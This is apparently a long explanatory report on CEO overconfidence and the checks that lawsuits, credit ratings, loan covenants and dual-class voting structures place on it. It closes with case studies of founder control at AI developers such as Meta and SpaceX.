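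In the model, the difference reverses when a company is close to failure. An ordinary chief executive then focuses on survival, but an overconfident one underestimates the danger and takes more risk. Schumacher and colleagues found both patterns in data on 847 American manufacturers from 1992 to 2014. Overconfident chief executives may therefore stick with a failing strategy while there is still time to change it, then take more risk when the company is close to failure.

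The World Economic Forum's *How biases influence CEOs throughout their careers* (2021) describes research that gives reasons to doubt that experience can cure managers' biases. One reason is that a chief executive makes few acquisitions in one tenure.

Chief executives also influence when outsiders hear bad news. *Does accounting conservatism mitigate the shortcomings of CEO overconfidence?* (2017) found that companies with overconfident chief executives performed better if they used conservative accounting. It explained that conservative accounts alert directors, lenders and other gatekeepers to problems sooner, which makes the chief executive more likely to face them. But Ahmed and Duellman's results imply that the companies most in need of such accounts are less likely to have them.

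Overconfident chief executives may still learn from losing their own money, as the share-purchase data suggested. But a forecasting error harms them much less, and criticism may not harm them if the critics have no power to act on it.

### Securities class actions

Chief executives cannot easily ignore lawsuits. In a securities class action, shareholders sue together over losses caused by a company's false statements or its hiding of bad news. Under the main American rule, they must show that someone at the company misled investors intentionally or recklessly, not just carelessly. An executive who sincerely believes what he or she says can still be reckless. A court that would defer to a board's honest decision to overpay for a company might therefore still hold the buyer liable for what its chief executive told investors about the purchase.

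Banerjee and colleagues studied these suits using data on S&P 1500 companies from 1996 to 2012, covering 22,873 company-years and 1,375 suits. By their options measure, the chief executive was overconfident in about half of the company-years. In an average year, shareholders sued 7.3% of the companies with overconfident chief executives and 4.5% of the others. Adjusting for differences such as size, growth and share performance narrowed the gap to 1.54 percentage points, so overconfidence raised the risk of a suit by about a third. Overconfidence among other senior executives raised the risk further.

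Among the companies that shareholders sued, those with overconfident chief executives were about as likely to lose as the others, which suggests that optimistic talk does not simply attract weak claims. Banerjee and colleagues obtained similar results with measures based on press coverage and on share purchases that lost money. Neither measure depends on the value of options. This helps answer the objection that valuable options are a sign of a high share price, which has further to fall.

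Overconfident chief executives seemed to change after shareholders sued their companies. Overconfidence raised the odds of a suit by about 37% at companies that shareholders had never sued, but did not raise them at companies sued before. Dismissals alone do not explain this, since the result held for chief executives who stayed for at least two, three or four more years. But the finding rests on only 882 company-years after a first suit, and the difference between the two groups of companies was not significant when Banerjee and colleagues used share purchases to measure overconfidence (p = 0.16).

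After a first suit, the average gain on the options chief executives kept also fell by about 15% of the exercise price, and the drop was at least as large in years when the shares had not fallen. Banerjee and colleagues concluded that the shock of a first suit reduces overconfidence. A suit could also teach executives to choose their words carefully, or prompt their lawyers to recommend selling. A chief executive who has only learned to make fewer promises could keep making bad acquisitions.

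The lawsuits may also affect hiring. If shareholders had sued under the previous chief executive, the odds that the next one was overconfident were about a third lower, although this estimate was just short of significance at the 5% level.

Class actions and boards seem to work together. At companies that did not yet meet the main board requirements of the Sarbanes-Oxley reform, a chief executive's overconfidence added 2.4 percentage points to the yearly risk of a suit before the reform and only 0.3 points afterward. The added risk did not fall in this way at companies that already complied, which is some evidence that the new directors and committees helped reduce it. Shareholders were also more likely to sue companies in which institutions owned more of the shares. Courts often choose a large investor to lead a case, so an institution that did nothing to stop a misleading statement may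 still help to punish it.

In *Overconfident CEOs are more likely to get sued* (2018), a university press release about the study, Banerjee called this "a dynamic, self-correcting system". But the correction is slow. The period in which a company allegedly misled investors lasted 652 days on average, and shareholders sued about 98 days after it ended. Over the 360 days before the suit, the median company's shares lost about 20% relative to the market. The company or its insurer usually pays any settlement, so a chief executive suffers more from the publicity and the risk of losing the job than from the settlement itself.

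How often shareholders sue also depends on local rules. Australia has disclosure laws similar to those in the United States but made it harder to form a class and fund a case. Banerjee and colleagues cite only 30 class actions against Australian listed companies between 1999 and 2010. Even if all 30 had involved the 500 largest companies, the yearly rate would have been 0.5%, compared with 4% to 5% or more in the American sample.

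### Credit ratings

Rating agencies judge how likely companies are to repay their debts. A lower rating makes borrowing more expensive, especially if it takes a company below "investment grade", because some institutions cannot hold bonds below that level. Agencies often assign a negative outlook as a warning before they lower a rating.

Khoo, Verousis and colleagues (2022), in *Restraining overconfident CEOs through credit ratings*, argued that these warnings should affect overconfident chief executives especially strongly. Because such executives are reluctant to issue shares, a downgrade threatens their preferred source of outside funding, cheap debt. Even if they disagreed with the agency's judgment, they would have to pay the higher interest rate. Ratings could therefore restrain chief executives without making them less confident.

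Khoo and colleagues studied 916 American companies between 2006 and 2019. Among those close to the investment-grade boundary, a negative credit rating outlook reduced the likelihood that an overconfident chief executive would make an acquisition by 15.7%, a larger drop than for other chief executives. Investors reacted well to the acquisitions overconfident chief executives made after such a warning, which suggests that these executives had become more selective.

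The rating itself was a weaker restraint. At highly rated companies, a one-notch upgrade reduced the likelihood of an acquisition under an overconfident chief executive by only 0.11%. At companies with low ratings, an upgrade made acquisitions more likely, by 3.66% under overconfident chief executives and 2.87% under others, presumably because it made borrowing easier.

The timing of warnings makes the main result harder to interpret. Agencies may assign a negative outlook because a company has just borrowed heavily for an acquisition, and such a company might pause anyway while it absorbs the purchase. Overconfident chief executives, who make more acquisitions, would then pause more often. In an article for GUBERNA, a Belgian institute for company directors, the same researchers advised boards to reconsider strategy when their company receives a negative outlook. They also urged directors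 to be most watchful when business is good, because overconfident chief executives are most aggressive then and agencies have the least reason to issue warnings.

### Loan covenants

Banks can set conditions before they lend. One such condition, a financial covenant, might require a company to keep its debt below four times its yearly earnings. If the company breaks the covenant, the bank can refuse further credit or demand early repayment. Usually the two sides renegotiate instead, and the bank can ask for changes in exchange for not enforcing these rights.

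Lenders seem to recognize overconfidence as a risk. Voon, Lin and Ma (2022) found in *Managerial overconfidence and bank loan covenant usage* that lenders imposed more financial covenants on companies with overconfident chief executives, and set some of them at stricter levels. The difference was larger at companies that investors expected to grow quickly, where an overconfident chief executive has more opportunities to overinvest.

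Stricter covenants do not make overconfident chief executives careful enough to comply. In *CEO overconfidence and debt covenant violations*, Lartey and Danso (2022) found that companies with more confident chief executives broke their covenants more often, even after adjusting for how strict the covenants were. This pattern did not hold for loans to companies with low credit ratings or for revolving credit lines, which let a company borrow and repay repeatedly. Lartey and Danso noted that monitoring is most beneficial for these loans.

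A covenant violation may still be useful because it gives the lender power before the company is in serious trouble. The study described in Chicago Booth's *Lenders in Charge* found that companies cut capital spending and made fewer cash acquisitions after their first violation, although the typical company was far from bankruptcy. The study covered companies in general, so it doesn't show whether lenders are as effective with overconfident chief executives.

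Charging more for risk is unlikely to restrain overconfident managers as well as covenants do. Some loans carry an interest rate that rises if the company's performance worsens, which should discourage borrowers who expect trouble. *Managerial Biases and Debt Contract Design* found that overconfident managers were more likely than others to take such loans and accepted steeper increases, presumably because they did not expect to pay them. Like share-based pay, these loans depend on the manager judging the risk correctly, whereas a covenant lets the lender act on its own judgment.

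Covenants may provide less protection than they used to. *Senior Lender Monitoring and Bankruptcy Inefficiency* describes looser thresholds and the spread of "covenant-lite" loans, which impose fewer conditions. It argues that banks can recover similar amounts with less intervention. Less intervention may suit the banks, but shareholders can lose a great deal on an acquisition even if the company can still repay its loans. Lenders can also be too cautious for shareholders, because they share in a risky project's losses but not in its profits beyond what they are owed.

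### Who can act in time

The table compares what each group can usually do about an acquisition at a company without a controlling founder.

| | Learns of the plan beforehand? | Can block it? | What it can do later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors | Yes, though often late | Yes | Dismiss the chief executive |
| Institutional shareholders | Rarely | Only if the deal needs their vote | Vote against directors, or sell |
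| Activist funds | Rarely | Only with other shareholders' support | Campaign to replace directors |
| Lenders | If the deal needs a loan or their consent | By refusing either | Act on a broken covenant |
| Rating agencies | Sometimes | No, but they can warn of a downgrade | Downgrade the company |
| Shareholders in a class action | No | No | Sue over false statements |

Apart from directors, only lenders regularly learn of a chief executive's plans early and have the power to refuse them. But a company with plenty of cash does not need lenders' permission, so an overconfident chief executive can most easily act alone there. Shareholders have more power over a chief executive's next decision than over the current one.

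Investors may also share the chief executive's optimism. Guoli Chen noted that struggling companies often "search for a saviour", and investors can be drawn to the same kind of person. If they like a bold plan, the share price rises, and the company can pay for acquisitions with its highly valued shares or raise money without borrowing from a bank. Shareholders who doubt the plan can sell to people who believe in it, which leaves fewer skeptics to support an activist or vote against the directors. The company may already have spent the money by the time poor results change the remaining shareholders' minds.

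## Comparisons of companies with and without founder control

Dual-class shares, which carry unequal voting rights, can let a founder outvote every other shareholder. Adams and Ferreira (2026), in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, found that about 35% of American companies going public in 2025 had such shares, up from about 10% in 2000.

### How a minority owner gets most of the votes

Suppose a fraction *f* of a company's shares carries *k* votes each and the rest carry one vote each. The people who hold the high-vote shares then have

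vote share = *kf* / (*kf* + 1 − *f*).

They have a majority when *kf* is greater than 1 − *f*, or when *f* is greater than 1/(*k* + 1). With ten votes per share, the most common ratio, the threshold is 1/11, or 9.1%. The table shows the vote share and the wedge (the gap between votes and ownership) for several stakes at that ratio.

| Share of the company owned | Share of the votes | Wedge (percentage points) |
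|---|---|---|
| 60% | 94% | 34 |
| 40% | 87% | 47 |
| 24% | 76% | 52 |
| 9.1% | 50% | 41 |
| 5% | 34% | 29 |

The wedge is widest when the holders own about 24% of the company. Below that, the wedge narrows even though the holders bear a smaller share of any loss. Some researchers therefore prefer the ratio of votes to ownership, which keeps rising as the stake shrinks, from 1.6 at the top of the table to 5.5 at the 9.1% threshold.

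Founders usually lose votes when they sell high-vote shares. Anderson and colleagues note in *The Control Risk Premium* that company bylaws often convert these shares into ordinary ones when the founding family sells them to outsiders. Suppose a company has 1,000 shares, of which the founder owns 200 with ten votes each and the other 800 have one vote each. The founder has 2,000 of the 2,800 votes, or 71%. If the founder sold 120 shares to outsiders and they converted to one vote each, the founder would have 800 of 1,720 votes, or 47%, and would no longer control the company.

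A new class of non-voting shares removes this constraint. Suppose the company gives every shareholder one non-voting share for each share they hold. The founder now owns 400 of 2,000 shares, which is still 20%, and can sell the 200 non-voting ones. The sale would cut the founder's stake to 10% but leave their share of the votes at 71%. The company can also pay employees or buy other businesses with non-voting shares without diluting anyone's votes. Once half of all shares are non-voting, the smallest stake that gives control falls from 9.1% to about 4.5%. Alphabet and the AI developer Anthropic both have a class of this kind, and Lichtenberg (2026) describes Anthropic's in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

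### Acquisitions and spending as the wedge widens

Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009), in *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies*, studied how American dual-class companies used their money between 1995 and 2003. Across 503 companies, directors and executives had 67% of the votes on average but owned 39% of the shares. Masulis and colleagues compared companies by the ratio of these two figures.

The acquisition data cover 410 purchases by 189 companies. On average, the buyer's shares rose 1.4% relative to the market over the five days around the announcement. When the ratio was one standard deviation (about 1.5) higher, the return was about one percentage point lower and the shares were about six percentage points more likely to fall.

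Masulis and colleagues also looked at whether companies called off deals that investors disliked. For the worst-received quarter of deals, the predicted chance of withdrawal was 9.3% at companies with the lowest ratios and 0.6% at those with the highest. These figures are rough because the sample includes only 24 withdrawn deals, but this result comes closest to showing how a controller responds to a warning from outside. A controller who goes ahead anyway might be self-serving and know the market is right, or be overconfident and think it is wrong.

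Investors also seemed to trust these companies less with cash. An extra dollar of cash held by the company was worth about eight cents less to shareholders for each standard deviation increase in the ratio, although this estimate was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.067). Large increases in capital spending added less to shareholder value at companies with a wide gap between votes and ownership.

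Chief executives of such companies also earned more. In 791 company-years at 150 companies, a one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio was associated with about $1.05 million more in annual pay, when the average was $3.5 million. The higher pay suggests self-dealing, since faith in the company's plans gives a controller no reason to demand more money, whereas either self-dealing or overconfidence could explain the results for acquisitions and spending.

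Adams and Ferreira point out that the ratio of insiders' votes to their ownership combines two effects, since it rises both when insiders have more votes and when they own less of the company. The distinction matters because financial incentives do little to restrain an overconfident founder. If overconfidence were the main problem, the damage should depend on the founder's votes and very little on the size of the stake.

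### Votes and ownership measured separately

*Extreme Governance* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2010) separates insiders' voting power from their share ownership, using a comprehensive list of American dual-class companies from 1995 to 2002, about 6% of all listed companies. In its simplest comparisons, companies were worth more, relative to the accounting value of their assets, when insiders owned more shares, and less when insiders had more votes. "Voting ownership is bad, economic ownership is good," Metrick said in Knowledge at Wharton's *The Effects of Dual-Class Ownership on Ordinary Shareholders*.

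The evidence linking votes to company value has proved weaker than the evidence linking ownership to value. Gompers and colleagues tried to account for other differences between companies by predicting which ones would choose dual-class shares from their characteristics at the time of listing, such as whether the company bore a person's name. In these tests, the link between votes and value lost nearly all its statistical significance, while the link between ownership and value generally remained significant. Adams and Ferreira also doubt the method, because a person's name often indicates a founding family, which may affect a company's value directly.

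In an earlier working paper, *Incentives vs. Control*, Gompers, Ishii and Metrick reported that companies in which insiders had more votes grew more slowly and spent less on equipment, research and advertising. They concluded that secure control leads managers to invest too little. Overconfidence should lead them to invest too much, so the typical controller in these data was probably protective rather than bold.

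*CEO Turnover at Dual-Class Firms* (Aran, Broughman and Pollman, 2026) describes how dual-class shares were once used mainly by family-owned and media companies, but many newer users are technology companies backed by venture capital, often with a founder as chief executive. Results from the 1990s may therefore be of little use in judging a founder who wants to spend heavily on a new technology.

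### How long chief executives stay

Adams and Ferreira tested whether special votes protect chief executives by checking whether those who have them stay longer. Using 3,290 companies that went public between 2000 and 2025, they estimated that the chief executive at the time of listing would spend 6.2 of the next ten years in the job at a dual-class company and 6.5 at a company with equal votes. Among founders, the difference was about seven weeks. Neither difference was statistically significant.

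Aran and colleagues compared 79 dual-class companies backed by venture capital with similar companies whose shares had equal votes. According to Adams and Ferreira's account of the 2025 version, the median chief executive stayed for 5.6 years after the listing at dual-class companies and 4.4 years at the others. Takeovers explained the whole gap, because buyers acquired 32% of the companies with equal votes but only 16% of the dual-class ones. The yearly chance of a chief executive leaving for another reason was nearly the same, at 7.0% and 7.6%, and poor performance seemed to cause a similar proportion of departures in both groups.

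These results count against the idea that founders with special shares cling to their jobs. But dual-class shares do not always mean founder control. Adams and Ferreira cite a study by Field and Lowry of companies that listed between 1988 and 2017. At nearly 60% of those with dual-class shares, the chief executive had less than a tenth of the votes. Founders who do control the votes can also resign by choice, so their departures do not show that a board could remove a founder who is mistaken and wants to stay.

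### Wider swings under powerful executives

One person's mistakes have a larger effect when they decide alone. Suppose three executives each misjudge a project's value by about $30 million, and their errors are unrelated. The average of their estimates will typically be off by only about $17 million, because their errors partly cancel. A company that relies on one executive's estimate will make both better and worse decisions than one that relies on the average.

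Adams, Almeida and Ferreira (2005), in *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance*, studied 336 large American companies between 1992 and 1999. They considered a chief executive more powerful if he or she had founded the company, was the only executive on the board, or also held the other top titles. Average monthly returns, adjusted for market movements, varied about twice as much among the fifth of companies with the most powerful chief executives as among the fifth with the least powerful. The powerful group included both the best and the worst performers.

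The clearest difference was in companies run by their founders, whose share returns were about 22% more volatile over time than those of other companies, after adjusting for size, age, debt, industry and other factors. In industries where managers have little freedom, such as oil refining, the chief executive's power made almost no difference to volatility. Artificial intelligence is likely to be at the other extreme, since developers can choose between very different research programs, products and levels of spending.

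Companies led by founders had higher profits and market values on average than other companies, which is hard to reconcile with the view that powerful chief executives mainly serve themselves. But Adams and colleagues chose their sample from the largest companies of 1998, so it excluded founders whose gambles had already ruined their companies. The average is therefore weak evidence of what shareholders should expect from a founder whose gambles have not yet succeeded or failed.

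The study also found that returns were no more variable at companies where the chief executive helped to choose the directors, which is a reason for caution about relying on the board. Adams and colleagues had suggested a possible explanation. Outside directors depend on the chief executive for information and take little part in daily decisions, so changing who they are may not spread power much. A founder's fellow executives may be a better source of second opinions, but if they all share the founder's enthusiasm, their errors will point the same way and will not cancel out.

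### An early advantage that fades

Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2024), in *The Life Cycle of Dual-Class Firm Valuation*, paired 563 companies that listed with dual-class shares between 1980 and 2019 with similar companies whose shares carried equal votes. At the end of the year of listing, the dual-class companies were worth on average 3.20 times the accounting value of their assets, and their counterparts 2.81 times. This 14% advantage shrank over time, and from the seventh year onward the dual-class companies were worth less than their counterparts.

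Only companies run by founders younger than 49 had a valuation advantage at the start, which suggests that investors were paying for the founder rather than the voting rules. Over the first eight years, insiders' average equity stake fell from 44% to 34%, and the gap between their share of the votes and their share of the equity grew from 15 to 23 percentage points. The later valuation discount was concentrated in companies where this gap had widened.

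Kim, Levit and Michaely (2026), in *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares*, studied companies that changed their voting rules after listing, which let them compare each company with its own past. Their data cover about 1,150 dual-class companies between 1971 and 2022, of which about 230 started with equal votes and later adopted dual-class shares. In the year of the change, the value of the companies that switched rose by 21% of the book value of their assets, relative to companies that kept equal votes. The gain lasted about five years and had essentially disappeared after ten, but citations to the companies' patents remained higher.

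The market's immediate reaction also depended on how long the company had been listed. When a company that had been listed for 12 years or less announced dual-class shares, its share price rose by 2.9% on average. The reaction at companies listed for longer was 3.5 percentage points lower, or slightly negative.

Kim and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which founders work harder if they know that shareholders cannot dismiss them once the work is done. Control also lets founders divert a growing part of the company's cash to their own purposes. If secure control leads a founder to create 20% more value, the shares are at first worth nearly 20% more than they would be with equal votes, because investors expect little diversion. The shares are worth the same as with equal votes once investors expect to lose a sixth of the company's future cash, and 16% less once they expect to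 lose 30%.

In the model, self-dealing causes the decline, but honest mistakes could produce the same pattern. A founder's judgment may suit a young company and later become outdated, while the founder remains just as sure of it. Kim and colleagues found that older dual-class companies adjusted their investment less to their opportunities when sales were growing slowly, and interpreted this as founders protecting what they had built. But a founder who sincerely expected a weak business to recover would be just as slow to cut it.

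Companies choose when to change their voting rules, so some of the early gain may reflect good timing. This is less likely because, before the switch, trends in value and patents were similar at companies that switched and those that did not. But many companies switched during the takeover battles of the 1980s, when special votes protected them from hostile buyers as well as from their own shareholders.

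### The case for founder control

In *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016), the legal scholars Goshen and Hamdani argued that an entrepreneur may have a valuable plan that investors cannot verify, because they lack the entrepreneur's information or interpret it differently. Control lets the entrepreneur carry out the plan despite their doubts. If it succeeds, all shareholders gain in proportion to their stakes, so an entrepreneur may want control without wanting to take money from other shareholders.

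A model by Chemmanur and Jiao, reviewed by Adams and Ferreira, shows how ordinary voting can discourage founders from choosing projects that take longer to prove their value. A founder can choose a project that succeeds quickly or a more valuable one that looks disappointing at first. Suppose the quick project is worth 100 and the slow one 150, but there is an even chance that poor early results will lead shareholders to replace the founder and abandon the slow project, leaving 40. The slow project is then worth 95 on average, so the founder chooses the quick one. A founder with secure control can choose the slow project and finish it, producing 150.

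The benefit depends on the founder's estimate being right. If the slow project is worth 80 but the founder sincerely believes it is worth 150, secure control costs shareholders 20. Shareholders cannot tell in advance whether the founder is right, because the founder is equally convinced and the early results are equally poor in either case.

Even directors who doubt a founder's plan may have reason to let it go ahead. Adams and Ferreira describe a 2024 model by Jiang and Laux in which a board that cares only about shareholders gives a visionary chief executive extra freedom, because being overruled weakens the executive's motivation. The earlier examples left out this drawback of a veto. Employees may also commit more fully to a strategy if they know the leader will not abandon it.

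Some theorists even argue that special voting rights can make it easier to replace a founder. In a model by Ferreira, Ornelas and Turner, a more capable buyer can take control without buying a large stake, and the founder keeps an economic interest in the company's success. This removes the usual haggling over price, and both sides want the more capable person in charge. But the model assumes that founders know how capable they are. An overconfident founder would sincerely claim to be the better choice and keep control.

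The returns on technology shares support the case. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor who tracks new listings, on American technology companies that have gone public since 1980. Over their first three years, companies with dual-class shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points, while those with equal votes trailed by 2.4 points. On average, investors in the dual-class companies did not suffer from having fewer votes.

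However, three years falls within the period in which the other studies find an advantage. A few very successful companies can also account for much of an average like this one. And founders of the most sought-after companies can most easily demand special voting rights, so those rights may reflect good prospects rather than cause them.

High returns can also mean that investors paid a low price because they saw a risk. Anderson and colleagues favor this explanation for dual-class companies controlled by founding families. According to Adams and Ferreira's summary of the research, shareholders with few votes at these companies earned about 2.5 percentage points more per year than shareholders at companies with equal votes and no controlling family. On this view, the founding family accepts a lower price for its shares in exchange for control, which fairly compensates outside investors for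 the risk that the family will misuse that control.

Sonnenfeld and Tian (2026), in *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, defend founder control more combatively. They accuse its critics of misreading Berle and Means, whose 1932 book made the separation of ownership and control a central concern of corporate governance. They read the book as a warning about companies with so many small shareholders that a hired manager with no stake could run them unchecked, a problem they argue a dominant founder solves. They also point to admired companies with dual-class shares, including Alphabet, Dell and Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway.

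A large owner can keep hired managers honest, but this guards against disloyalty, not bad judgment. When the owner is the one making the mistake, as may have happened when Viacom bought Paramount, concentrated voting power leaves no one in a position to object. Wider swings in performance will also produce some spectacular successes even if founder control does nothing for the average company, so a list of successful founders does not show that founder control helps.

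### The missing test of overconfidence under founder control

Voting power does not measure overconfidence, and none of the comparisons above tried to separate overconfident controllers from realistic ones. The most direct connection comes from a study of S&P 1500 companies by Lee, Hwang and Chen (2017), *Are founder CEOs more overconfident than professional CEOs?*, which found that founders were more overconfident than chief executives hired later. The founders used fewer negative words on Twitter and in calls with investors, made more optimistic earnings forecasts, and were more likely to hold on to stock options.

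According to Outlook Business' *Disposable confidence*, the study also suggests that investors miss this overconfidence and so overvalue founders' companies. If so, part of the early advantage that Cremers and colleagues found at companies with young founders may reflect excessive optimism among investors, which fades as results come in. Ritter's figures do not fit this explanation well, because overvalued shares should do badly in their first few years, but dual-class technology shares did well.

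No published study appears to have tested whether overconfidence does more damage when the chief executive controls the votes, which may be partly because there are too few cases. Kolasinski and Li had only about 1,150 company-years with an overconfident chief executive. If 6% of these also involved dual-class shares, as among all listed companies, only about 70 would have both. Researchers could find more by using a looser measure of overconfidence, but this would also include more executives whose confidence was justified.

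The usual measures of overconfidence also work less well for controlling founders. A founder may keep or buy shares just to protect a majority of the votes. Founders who already own a large stake may receive few stock options, so the options measure has little data to use. Measures based on speech and forecasts, like those Lee and colleagues used, avoid both problems. Sales of non-voting shares could also be informative, because a founder who keeps them is more likely to believe in their value.

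Until someone runs such a test, the best substitute is Kolasinski and Li's estimate for companies with weak boards, where overconfidence multiplied the odds of an acquisition by 1.5. Few chief executives in their sample controlled the votes, so even a weak board could usually have dismissed them. The effect could be larger under a founder whom nobody can dismiss, or smaller if founders would rather build their own products than buy other companies. In that case, their overconfidence would affect research and capital spending, which studies of acquisitions do not measure.

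## Case studies: AI developers and the power to overrule a founder

Case studies can show which checks on a chief executive exist, who could use them, and whether anyone has. At Meta and SpaceX, the founder controls the votes. At OpenAI in 2023, the board had full legal power over the chief executive but could not make his dismissal last. Case studies cannot show how often such checks work, because nobody knows what the same company would have done without them. They also cannot show that a particular executive is overconfident, since a sound bet and a mistaken one can look alike until the results are known.

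### How Meta's outside shareholders vote

Mark Zuckerberg founded Facebook, now Meta, in 2004 and still runs it. He owns about 13.4% of the company but has about 60.6% of the votes (Gerut, 2026, *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California*). Most of his shares carry ten votes each, while publicly traded shares carry one. He can elect every director without anyone else's support.

Meta does not publish voting results by share class, so analysts estimate how outside shareholders voted by assuming that Zuckerberg followed management's recommendations and subtracting his ten-vote shares from the totals. The Illinois State Treasurer's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2026) used this method and estimated that 83.8% of the other votes in 2024, and 82.4% in 2025, favored ending the dual-class structure. Most outside shareholders also supported proposals for reports on child safety and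 AI-generated misinformation. All of these proposals failed.

The same method works for the May 2026 results in Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). The ten-vote shares had 3.42 billion votes at that meeting. The proposal to end the dual-class structure received 1.31 billion votes in favor and 3.65 billion against. If all the ten-vote shares opposed it, only about 0.22 billion of the votes against came from other shares. The table leaves out abstentions.

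| Vote in May 2026 | Estimated support among other votes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| End the dual-class structure | 85% | Failed |
| Publish results for each share class | 65% | Failed |
| Re-elect Mark Zuckerberg as a director | 79% | Elected |
| Re-elect John Elkann as a director | 44% | Elected |
| Report on oversight of AI data use | 33% | Failed |
| Assess data protection in AI chatbots | 21% | Failed |

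Elkann kept his seat although most outside votes went against him. At many companies where all shares have equal votes, he would have had to offer his resignation. Outside shareholders seem to want the power to overrule Zuckerberg more than they want to remove him, although some may have supported him because opposing him was pointless.

Zuckerberg renamed Facebook as Meta in 2021 to signal a bet on virtual reality, and the division responsible for it lost more than $10 billion every year from 2021 to 2024. Spending on AI is much larger. According to Gerut, Meta expected capital spending of $135 billion to $140 billion in 2026. In the third quarter, its capital spending was $34.9 billion and its revenue was $64.6 billion. Its free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was negative.

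Neither bet proves that Zuckerberg was overconfident. The virtual-reality losses could have come from a reasonable gamble, and OpenAI, which has no controlling founder, has also been raising large sums for AI. But if he had badly misjudged either technology, no shareholder vote could have stopped him.

### Non-voting shares to pay for AI

Founder control used to limit how Meta could raise money. Every new voting share it sold or gave to employees reduced Zuckerberg's percentage of the votes. For years Meta offset this by buying back shares, which helped raise his percentage from 53.7% in 2013 to 60.6%. The buybacks used cash that Meta could have spent on AI, and by October 2026 it had gone four quarters without buying back shares.

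In May 2026, Meta's management forecast that the company would need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years (Rijo, 2026, *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions*). Zuckerberg told a special committee of directors that he would not support a large share sale that reduced his voting power. Gerut reported that Meta could have raised about $700 billion in equity before he lost his voting majority, so it was not in immediate danger.

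The committee, made up of Robert Kimmitt, Charles Songhurst and Tony Xu, met 33 times over eight months. According to Dina (2026), *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan*, Zuckerberg asked in August for a pay package and 20 new non-voting shares for every existing share. The committee called the request "excessive". It offered non-voting shares only if California adopted a proposed wealth tax, and only enough to cover his tax bill.

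Zuckerberg rejected this because he did not want to negotiate again whenever another government proposed a similar tax. Gioino (2026), in *Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes*, reported that he also questioned why the committee cared about keeping the existing ratio of his votes to his ownership. In September he told the committee that he would soon have to start establishing residency outside California. The committee had already called it "crucial" that he stay close to Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI unit. At one point the committee's members discussed resigning.

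Under the final agreement, every shareholder receives one non-voting "Class C" share for each share they own. Zuckerberg can sell 20% of his new shares immediately. For each additional new share he sells, he must also sell a voting share or convert one to an ordinary share. He also agreed to stay in California, or wherever Meta has its headquarters, for eight years, with some exceptions.

Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026) adds that further dividends of these shares depend on "extraordinary stock price targets". Zuckerberg's holding companies, with 56.1% of the votes, approved the plan in writing on October 20, 2026, so Meta did not need a shareholder meeting. The change takes effect on January 19, 2027.

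If Zuckerberg could sell every new share freely, his ownership would fall from 13.4% to 6.7%, because the number of shares in the company would double. He would bear $6.70 of every $100 the company lost, instead of $13.40, and keep all his votes. The restriction on sales changes this considerably.

| | Ownership | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new shares | 13.4% | 60.6% |
| After selling the 20% he can sell freely | 12.1% | 60.6% |
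| After selling all his new shares, if he faced no restriction | 6.7% | 60.6% |
| After selling all his new shares and converting the required voting shares | 6.7% | about 30% |

If Zuckerberg sold voting and non-voting shares together until he was about to lose his voting majority, he would own about 7.8% of Meta, compared with about 9.1% under the old structure. The committee's restriction therefore kept most of the existing link between his votes and his ownership.

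It does not limit how many non-voting shares Meta itself can sell. If the company, worth about $1.5 trillion in mid-2026, sold $300 billion of them, Zuckerberg's ownership would fall from 13.4% to about 11.2%, but his votes would not change.

The Viacom case suggested that the size of a founder's stake may matter little if the founder is honestly mistaken. The more important change for an overconfident founder is being able to raise money without losing voting power. Under the old rules, a founder who kept selling shares to pay for a failing plan would eventually have lost control. Now investors can only refuse to buy or demand a lower price.

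### Lawsuits over the plan

On October 27, 2026, two union funds and two individual investors asked the Delaware Court of Chancery to block the new shares. According to Dina, they allege that Zuckerberg "bullied" the committee by threatening to leave California and to block any new voting shares. They say the threat to leave was empty because the tax would apply to anyone who lived in the state on January 1, 2026.

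They also argue that the three committee members were not independent. Xu had disclosed a friendship with Zuckerberg but said it would not affect his judgment. Outside shareholders apparently did not distrust the three in May, before learning the terms. Their support, by the same estimate as above, ranged from 72% for Xu to 97% for Songhurst.

These are allegations in a lawsuit, but nobody disputes that the committee won concessions. Its leverage probably came partly from Delaware law. Courts there examine a controlling shareholder's deals with the company more closely unless independent directors or the other shareholders have approved them, so Zuckerberg had a reason to want the committee's approval. An ordinary decision to build data centers involves no such deal, so he would not need a special committee to approve it, even if it cost far more than the shares in dispute.

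Lawsuits are also slow. Shareholders brought a case on Facebook's behalf in 2018, and it reached a proposed settlement more than seven years later (Delaware Court of Chancery, *Notice of Proposed Settlement*, 2025). By then, Meta had made its bet on virtual reality and begun another on AI.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, has had non-voting shares since 2014. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together have a majority of the votes, but neither is chief executive. They could dismiss the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, if he became overconfident. Nobody could dismiss the founders in the same way, though each needs the other's support to outvote everyone else.

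### SpaceX and Elon Musk

SpaceX became an AI developer in February 2026 when it acquired xAI, which makes the Grok models, and it sold shares to the public in June. Elon Musk is its founder, chief executive and chairman. According to orthogonal.info's *The SpaceX 424B Prospectus Is Free on SEC EDGAR* (2026), the final prospectus puts his share of the votes after the offering at 82.4%, or 82.3% if the banks bought all the extra shares available to them.

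Press figures from before the offering put Musk's share of SpaceX's voting power between about 79%, in The Next Web's *SpaceX's public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026), and 85.1%, in the Star-Telegram. The differences may reflect earlier drafts or different ways of counting shares, but they don't affect his control in practice because every figure is far above half. He owns about 42% of the company, roughly three times Zuckerberg's share of Meta.

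Musk has more protection than a majority of votes would give him. Wang and Binnie reported for Reuters in April that only holders of Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, can remove him as chief executive or chairman, and he controls most of those shares. Meta's directors could vote to dismiss Zuckerberg, although he could then replace them.

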